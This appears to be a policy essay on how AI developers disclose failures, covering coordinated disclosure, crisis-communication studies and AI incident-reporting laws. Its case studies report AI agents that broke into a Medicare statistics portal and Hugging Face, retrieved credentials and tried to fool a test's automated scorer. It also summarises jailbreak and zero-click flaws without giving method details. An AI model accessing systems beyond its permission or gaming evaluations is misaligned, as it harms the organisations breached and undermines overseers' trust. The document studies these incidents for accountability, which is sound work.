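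The industry may well lack a standard, but OpenAI could have emailed the moderators without one. The moderators were cleaning up after its agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so telling them would have revealed little to anyone hostile. The company also refused to answer when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of other cases like its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it was told.

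### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers handle unfixed flaws through a standard process called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it. They confirm that it exists and agree with the finder on a publication date, often about 90 days away. They then build, test and distribute a fix. Finally, one or both sides publish the details so that users can check whether they were exposed and other engineers can avoid the same mistake.

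The date matters because an owner could otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. If the owner does nothing, the finder may publish anyway. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, users need a warning sooner, even before a full repair exists.

The process worked well for a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Attackers could have used the flaw to steal Gmail data. OpenAI told Radware that it had patched the flaw on September 3, 2025, and the public heard about it on September 18, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*. Researchers had found no sign that anyone had exploited it. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) notes that an attack needed no action from the victim, so users could have protected themselves only by disconnecting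 their email. An earlier warning would have let them do that, but it would also have pointed attackers to the flaw.

OpenAI could repair that flaw on its own servers, for everybody at once. A jailbreak can seldom be fixed so completely, because attackers can reword a prompt in countless ways. In over 99 percent of cases, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique that Amazon had reported. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts get through and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be acceptable, but the flaw is not fixed in the sense that coordinated disclosure assumes, so a developer that promised to publish "once it is fixed" could stay silent forever.

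A developer can instead set a date for publishing the kind of jailbreak, its severity and how often the repair fails, while keeping the prompts private for as long as they still work. Readers could then judge the intervention without being able to repeat the attack.

Other companies' models may share the weakness, so the developer also has to warn those companies, and each one it tells makes a leak more likely. For open-weight models, there may be no safe date to disclose the weakness, since many copies may never be fixed.

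Coordinated disclosure is also designed for cases where the finder is a helpful outsider, but this isn't always the case. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a flaw in an Australian government server that it knew about because its own agent had used the flaw to break in.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI and the government both said no medical records were involved.

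| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
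| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| September 29 | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Most of these dates come from government emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials had earlier dated the breach June 18, its date in American time.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff saw it the next day. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, which is a failure of monitoring. It then kept what it knew to itself for about four weeks.

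Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained those weeks to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6, saying the company had wanted to "understand more of the facts" before it contacted the affected organisations (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI had a lot to investigate. It was reviewing billions of agent runs and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

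An open investigation can justify silence about the cause, but OpenAI stayed silent about the event itself. Waiting also did little to make its account more accurate. In its September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In its September 29 statement, reproduced in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may understandably have discovered this between the two dates. But it had waited four weeks for the facts and still had to change an important one, so it could have sent the same warning in August and corrected it later.

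The company had been much faster in July. It found evidence on July 20 that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and publicly took responsibility the next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It was still investigating then too, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was looking. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

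OpenAI made the delay worse by describing a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox where members of the public report flaws. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency noticed it. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon said his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. But OpenAI was reporting that its own software had already been inside the agency's system, which an agency needs to hear from a senior person by telephone, not through an inbox suited to strangers who have spotted a weakness.

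Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of notification "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that his concern was an agent climbing a fence without being told to.

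The government also kept the breach secret for two weeks. It had a better reason, at least at first, because the flaw was still open and an announcement would have drawn attackers to it. The government used the time to confirm the flaw, close the portal and move the data to more secure systems. But some of the delay came from slow internal communication. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which is partly a concern about appearances.

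OpenAI's apology seems to have helped. Albanese responded that the company had been "very constructive and open" since the breach became public, according to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). At the inquiry, Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and promised immediate notice and regular updates in future. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that an Anthropic representative told the same hearing his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", though this claim was untested because Anthropic had found no such breach in Australia.

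Prosecuting developers for breaches they voluntarily report gives them a reason to keep quiet, unless the government also makes reporting compulsory and punishes silence more severely. OpenAI reported a breach that Australia had failed to detect and may now be charged, while a company that said nothing might have avoided prosecution. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

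### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a company tells regulators most, but not all, of the truth. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The vehicle struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise briefed officials the next day. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered in three meetings. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, as saying that they "remained silent" about what officials probably could not see. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report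 on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees had known about the dragging but hadn't told the colleagues giving the briefing, who found out while watching the video with officials.

According to Luu's summary, Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. They were right that the other driver had hit the woman first. But Cruise's software alone caused the dragging, so regulators needed that fact most when deciding whether the cars should stay on the road. The woman's privacy would have been a good reason not to publish the footage, but it didn't justify leaving the dragging out of a private briefing.

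California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation. EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes Quinn Emanuel, which called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound". Nine senior people left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce, according to Carscoops. These losses probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports (The Verge Today, 2024), and two months later Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

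Cruise might have lost its permit over the accident even if it had been open, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from its silence. But the silence shifted the issue from Cruise's software to its honesty, which is harder to fix with a software update.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise chose to investigate its conduct, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that Cruise's leaders and employees had not set out to deceive anyone. Cruise later admitted in a criminal settlement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two conclusions don't flatly contradict each other, because the firm looked mainly at dealings with officials across many meetings, while the charge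 concerned a particular written report. Still, anyone who had relied on the firm's finding would have judged Cruise too kindly. The investigation also helped Cruise, because prosecutors cited it, along with the company's cooperation, when they agreed to defer prosecution. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise must also give them annual reports.

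### Letting an outsider read the evidence

If a developer can't publish everything, it can let an independent reviewer read the evidence and publish conclusions. OpenAI tried this after the Hugging Face attack, inviting two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

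The reviewers read material that OpenAI would probably not have made public, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. Their visit was supposed to last two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. The three of them could not read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

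METR's review changed the public account of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Early reports had suggested that the agents were stealing the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. A company that believed the first account might only secure the answers better, which would do little about agents that were trying to fool the scorer. METR could publish this finding without giving readers instructions for a break-in.

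METR also found a sensible way to handle secrets. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of the review. METR stated on the front page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If they had disagreed about a serious omission, METR could have used that statement to warn readers that something was missing. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase.

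However, OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The review covered June 26 to July 13 and left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents had done, but not of how OpenAI had responded or whether its repairs would work. Cruise's law firm, by contrast, studied the conduct of the company's staff.

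The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed to the deeper problem that groups such as METR need the companies' goodwill to get access again. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models during the investigation. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

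The footnote is to METR's credit, but it confirms Krueger's point. If a regulator could appoint the reviewer and set the scope, much of the pressure would be removed, but the review would start more slowly. The Decoder reported that METR had argued in July for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the findings. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR review unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents.

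A developer that withdraws a model because of a jailbreak could use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. The reviewer would receive the working prompts, test them on the model before and after the repair, and publish the failure rates and a statement about anything the developer had removed.

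## When should a developer first speak, and does an apology help?

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's Jason Kwon concluded that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. Experiments on crisis communication mostly support him. But the benefit of speaking first is small, and nearly all the experiments used invented people or companies.

### Telling people before others do

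Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a person or organisation reveals its own failure before somebody else does. They first studied it in the courtroom, where Kipling Williams and colleagues found in 1993 that people were less likely to think a defendant guilty if the defence had disclosed the damaging facts itself. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to companies. Their readers found a company more credible if it announced its own crisis, which made the crisis seem less severe.

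The best recent estimate of how much confessing first helps comes from Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. They pooled six of their own experiments, including unpublished ones, with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates. Each student read about a politician who had taken a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient, and learned of the misconduct either from the culprit or from someone else. Confessing first raised ratings of trustworthiness (r = 0.13), credibility (r = 0.09) and expertise (r = 0.08). These correlations are small. Even for trustworthiness, the source of the news explains less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

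They also tested confessions in which the culprit explained why he was confessing, or how he had found the problem, without revealing anything more about the offence. A developer that doesn't yet know the cause could give the same kinds of explanation. In the main experiment, with 201 students, the politician's trustworthiness on a nine-point scale was 3.76 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. It rose to 5.63 when he added his reasons and 5.73 when he described how he had found the donation. Not every experiment found these extra gains. The paper reports them as r = 0.13 in the pooled data, the same as for confessing first, but the test statistics are only half as large, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.07. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

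AI developers rarely use any of this. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reviewed 64 reports of responses to AI incidents and found only five that were official and proactive, one of them Microsoft's post about Tay. Even that post appeared after the public had read the tweets. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found public statements by the responsible party in 541 of 1,060 incidents, and said they were typically reactions to the press, legal threats or public anger.

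Early disclosure doesn't always help. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, so a company whose announcement reads like public relations may lose this benefit. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that early disclosure may work differently in Western and non-Western cultures. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that people give more credit for a confession when nobody else was likely to discover the offence. A developer whose chatbot is insulting people in public therefore can't expect much credit for announcing the problem, though users still need the warning.

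### Does a company that speaks first still need to apologise?

*The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012) reports an experiment that Claeys ran with Veroline Cauberghe. In it, 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians, with an average age of 34, read about fraud at a fictional computer hardware company. The story varied in whether the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and in whether the company then gave only the facts or also apologised.

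| Who revealed the fraud | Facts only | Facts and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

The numbers are the company's average credibility ratings out of 7. An apology made a substantial difference after the prosecutor's announcement but hardly any after the company's own. Claeys concluded that a company that speaks first doesn't need to apologise.

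That conclusion is too strong for the data. The test of whether the apology's effect depended on timing gave p = 0.056, just short of the usual standard for significance. Only 73 people read that the company had revealed the fraud itself, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit from apologising. All four ratings were also below the midpoint of the scale, so even the best message left people doubting the company. A safer conclusion is that a developer should certainly apologise if someone else revealed the problem first.

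### Matching the response to the blame

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory is the standard guide to what a company should say. Under this theory, the more responsibility people assign to the company for the crisis, the more it should accept.

| Type of crisis | Blame on the company | Suggested response | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Little | Deny responsibility | An outsider sabotages the model |
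| Accidental | Some | Give an excuse or play down the harm | A fault that good testing would have missed |
| Preventable | A great deal | Apologise or compensate | A release without a required safety test |

Deciding which row applies is difficult. Choi (2024) notes in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* that the theory treats technical errors as accidents, whereas AI failures often come from choices about data and incentives. A failure may also move to a lower row as facts emerge. The flattering version of GPT-4o looked like an accident until OpenAI disclosed that its testers had noticed something wrong. Microsoft placed Tay's failure in the first row by blaming a coordinated attack, but a failure caused by a leftover testing command would have belonged in the last row.

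Experiments have given the theory mixed support. Claeys's first test found no advantage in matching the response to the crisis. In a later one, 267 people read about a preventable crisis at a fictional water-purification company, which either accepted responsibility or denied it. Accepting responsibility raised attitudes toward the company from 3.0 to 3.8 out of 7 among people who felt personally involved, but made no significant difference among the rest. *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, a commentary on a pooled analysis of such studies, also accepts that the theory has limits and that other approaches sometimes work better.

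Claeys also varied the tone of the message. When the company accepted responsibility, involved readers rated it 4.6 after a factual message and 2.9 after an emotional one. Customers who have built their work around a model are among the most involved readers, so a developer should probably write to them plainly and keep expressions of anguish short.

### Incompetence and dishonesty

People may blame a company as much for a mistake as for a lie, but an apology affects the two differently. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview in which an accountant was accused of understating a client's income on a tax return. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

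Apologising generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of ignorance, while denying worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This reversal was clearest in ratings of her integrity (a standardised effect of 0.44) and much weaker in students' willingness to hire her (0.20) or give her responsibilities (0.14). Ratings of her competence showed no significant reversal. Neither response restored trust to its level before the accusation.

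Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people weigh evidence about ability and honesty. Even a good accountant can make a mistake, so one mistake is weak evidence that she lacks ability, and an apology suggests that she will do better. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they take a single admission of cheating as proof that she is dishonest.

Later studies disagree about whether this holds for organisations. Fuoli et al. studied companies and found that denial outperformed apology. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology gained some trust because people considered it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but also lost some, presumably because it confirmed who was to blame.

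Developers can't always choose what they are accused of. Anthropic described the faults in Claude Code as engineering mistakes, but many users suspected the company of secretly saving money. Anthropic could not deny the hidden limits on Fable 5 because it had described them in its own system card. Its apology may have confirmed some people's suspicions, but it came with a change that users could see.

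### When the first statement turns out to be wrong

Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 444 students, in which an official board later found the accountant guilty or innocent. A denial damaged trust more than an apology when the board found her guilty, but an apology left her less trusted than a denial when it found her innocent, since she seemed to have confessed to something she hadn't done. This is the main experimental argument against guessing at a cause in a first statement, even when the developer guesses that it was at fault.

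The one exception was that an accountant rightly accused of dishonesty fared almost as well on most measures if she lied about it as if she confessed. Kim and colleagues thought this irrational and urged managers to reward honesty more. Lying is still a bad choice for a developer. A company has to rely on many more people to stay silent than an applicant might, and some OpenAI employees told Reuters about the German wiki. Lying can also lead to a criminal fine, as it did for Cruise, and users who believe a false denial go on relying on a faulty model.

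Saying nothing is also risky. In two laboratory studies in different countries, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested replies that neither confirmed nor denied an accusation. These replies worked poorly for both kinds of failure because they didn't reject the charge or promise improvement. "We are aware of reports and are looking into them" is close to such a reply. A holding statement that confirms the failure and leaves only the cause open is better.

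The accountant never corrected herself, so the experiment can't show how people treat a company that admits its first account was wrong. The research on stealing thunder suggests that such a company would do better than one that waits for a reporter to reveal the error. *Crisis leadership*, a review of more than 30 crises, recommends that the chief executive speak publicly to revise earlier statements but stay in the background at the height of the crisis. A product manager could therefore sign the first notice, and the chief executive could take over if an important part proves false.

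### Apologies after an AI fails

Most experiments on AI failures test an apology by either the company or the machine. The company's apology more closely resembles a rollback notice.

Choi ran the most relevant study, with 532 Americans recruited online. They read about an invented company, Hexxa, whose AI hiring tool favoured men. Hexxa either denied using the tool to judge candidates, said the results did not reflect its values, or apologised by admitting the problem and promising a solution. The apology helped Hexxa's reputation and its relationship with the public more than the other two replies did, but many of the direct effects were not statistically significant. Stronger expressions of care for the people affected improved results whichever reply Hexxa gave.

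Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested the opposite approach, blaming customers. They showed 586 Americans a news story about an airline's faulty chatbot, then a statement from the airline accusing its customers of misusing it. When the statement expressed empathy, the airline's reputation scored about 4.3 out of 7, regardless of whom the news story had blamed. Without empathy, it scored 3.96 when the story also blamed customers and 3.46 when it blamed the airline, the developer or the chatbot. These results show that empathy softens an accusation, but not that accusing customers is wise, because no participant read an apology or an ordinary explanation.

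A statement also has to overcome the opinions people already have about AI. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and put more blame on companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Meta had this problem after overselling Galactica. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, 447 journalism and communication students also found a crisis statement less credible when they thought an AI had written it.

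Studies of apologies by the machine itself are less directly relevant, but they all support giving an explanation. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up, and some found the replies too long. *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) compared apologies and follow-up questions with technical explanations among 357 people, and saw potential in both. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier work with robots that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective repairs, and that specific explanations work better than generic ones.

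The evidence on where to place blame is less consistent. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot that took the blame did better than one that denied it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances worked best, and adds that apologies, denials, promises and explanations have had mixed results overall.

The clearest risk is in promising to improve. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes a study in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its first failure. xAI was in a similar position in July 2025, when Grok failed less than two months after the company had promised new checks.

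*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which studied real conversations instead of staged ones, found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor that a student would keep talking to it. The apology may not be why students continued, though. ChatGPT usually apologises after a user objects, and a student who objects is probably already determined to get an answer.

### From a questionnaire to millions of users

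In much of this research, students read one message about a stranger and fill in a form a few minutes later. They have lost no work and have no history with the company, whereas users of a withdrawn model may have relied on it for months. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which denial restored cooperation better than admission when people had dealt with each other for longer. Kim and colleagues expected their own results to hold in longer relationships but had not tested this.

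Participants in experiments also have to read the company's statement, but most users of a popular product never will. Even in Claeys's experiment, 23 percent of the people who read the company's own disclosure did not realise it came from the company. Users will hear about a withdrawal from an error message, a headline or an angry post, and may then see several company employees give different explanations, as Google's did over Gemini.

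Another weakness is that people's ratings of a company may not predict what they do. Someone who calls a company dishonest on a form may keep using its product because it is the best available. Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, reviewed the literature and found better evidence for effects on blame, trust and satisfaction than for effects on lasting reputation or sales.

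The direction of the main results probably applies to AI developers better than their size does. Speaking first helped both a politician and a doctor, and being contradicted by later evidence hurt the accountant whether the charge was ignorance or dishonesty. The advantage of denying dishonesty is the result least likely to hold in practice, because a large company's denial attracts people who are paid to disprove it.

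### What to write when the cause is unknown

The evidence favours a short, factual notice that confirms the failure, admits that the cause is unknown and apologises only for what the developer is sure of. A developer whose model gave wrong answers can apologise for them whatever the cause turns out to be, but if it apologises for careless testing and then discovers sabotage, it will have to retract the apology.

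Suppose that a model used for general questions has begun giving wrong drug doses. The developer could write:

> At 09:40 UTC today we switched our assistant back to last week's version after a routine check found that the new version was giving some wrong answers about medicine doses. The earliest wrong answer we have found is from 07:05. We do not yet know the cause or how many people received wrong answers. If you asked about a dose this morning, please check the answer with a pharmacist or doctor before using it. We are telling you before our investigation is finished so that you can do this now. We are sorry for the wrong answers. We will post an update on this page by 13:00 UTC, even if we have not found the cause.

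The person in charge of the product should sign the notice by name. The notice explains how the company found the fault and why it is speaking early, the two additions that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested. One might have been enough for the company's reputation, but here both also give users practical information. The notice describes the wrong answer at 07:05 as the earliest found so far, which will still be true if engineers later find one from 06:30.

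In the notice, the company promises only an update at a stated time, which it can deliver even if it has not solved the problem. Promising "This will never happen again" would be worse, since nobody can guarantee that before knowing the cause. The company also does not mention attackers or say that no other answers were affected, because it has not yet checked.

If the company already knows that it skipped a required test, it should say so in the first notice and apologise for that too, as the WizardLM team did.

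## What notice does the law require?

The AI laws in force would seldom require a developer to warn its users, even if it found wrong drug doses in its assistant's answers. Most of these laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government office, which usually keeps the report confidential. Duties to warn users directly come mainly from product safety law, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind.

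The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from tampering or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if the danger is imminent | No, only anonymised yearly summaries |
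| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A similar list | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that breaks the Act's rules | Immediately | Distributors and business users, plus regulators if there is a risk | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National regulators | Not automatically |
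| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Not automatically |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None | None | A federal clearinghouse | No duty to publish |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems | A "covered incident" | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | No, but users would hear of a shutdown order |

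### California and New York

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report can be very short. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to say whether it has told its users.

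California exempts these reports from its public records law, as Sidley notes, so customers have no right to read them. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

The larger problem is that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Presumably this was because nobody had been hurt. On the same reading, Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 would not have required a report either, even if SB 53 had already been in force.

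OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

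SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A developer that withdraws a model may therefore stay silent about such a risk, but it can't announce that there was never any danger without a reasonable basis. The law also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model, which could include a withdrawn model that returns after heavy retraining.

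New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul had it amended to match. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it lets the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as its length. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, but Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote the December 2025 agreement as starting New York's clock once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. Under that wording, a company could take three weeks to decide that an event qualified, report it two days later and still meet New York's deadline, though it might already have missed California's. Berman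 and Oberfield add that Hochul wanted to let companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. That is sensible because a company may have to write the report before it knows the cause.

Under the RAISE Act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, even when the failure harms a user, according to IRMI. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

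### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two sets of duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for screening job applicants, deciding on credit or running medical devices, but usually not ordinary chatbots.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers (the organisations that use the system). If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform regulators. Article 20 does not require the provider to notify people affected by the system's decisions, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool.

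The Act also uses "withdrawal" narrowly, to mean stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service after deployers have received it is a "recall". A company could therefore confuse European regulators by writing to them about a "withdrawal" when it has cut off existing customers.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also inform regulators before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A company rolling back a model should therefore keep the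 faulty version and its logs.

Articles 20 and 73 have little practical effect yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The postponement covers Article 20 directly. Article 73 is in another part of the Act, but it has little to apply to until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect.

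The duties for general-purpose models are already in force. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
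|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The initial reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. If the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This sequence resembles a holding statement, updates and a postmortem, except that the developer sends every report to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, though Article 55 also binds Meta.

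Five days is short compared with the four weeks or so that OpenAI took to notify the Australian agency after documenting the Medicare breach. If the portal had been in Europe and the breach had counted as serious, the code would have required a report within days. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and the agency that needed to fix the vulnerability might still not have been told.

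### Washington

The federal government imposes no comparable reporting duty. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, can exchange information about possible vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The clearinghouse could help a developer warn its rivals about a shared weakness before publishing anything, but it gives users no right to be told about it.

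A much stronger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to suspend or shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it on July 23, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as still in committee.

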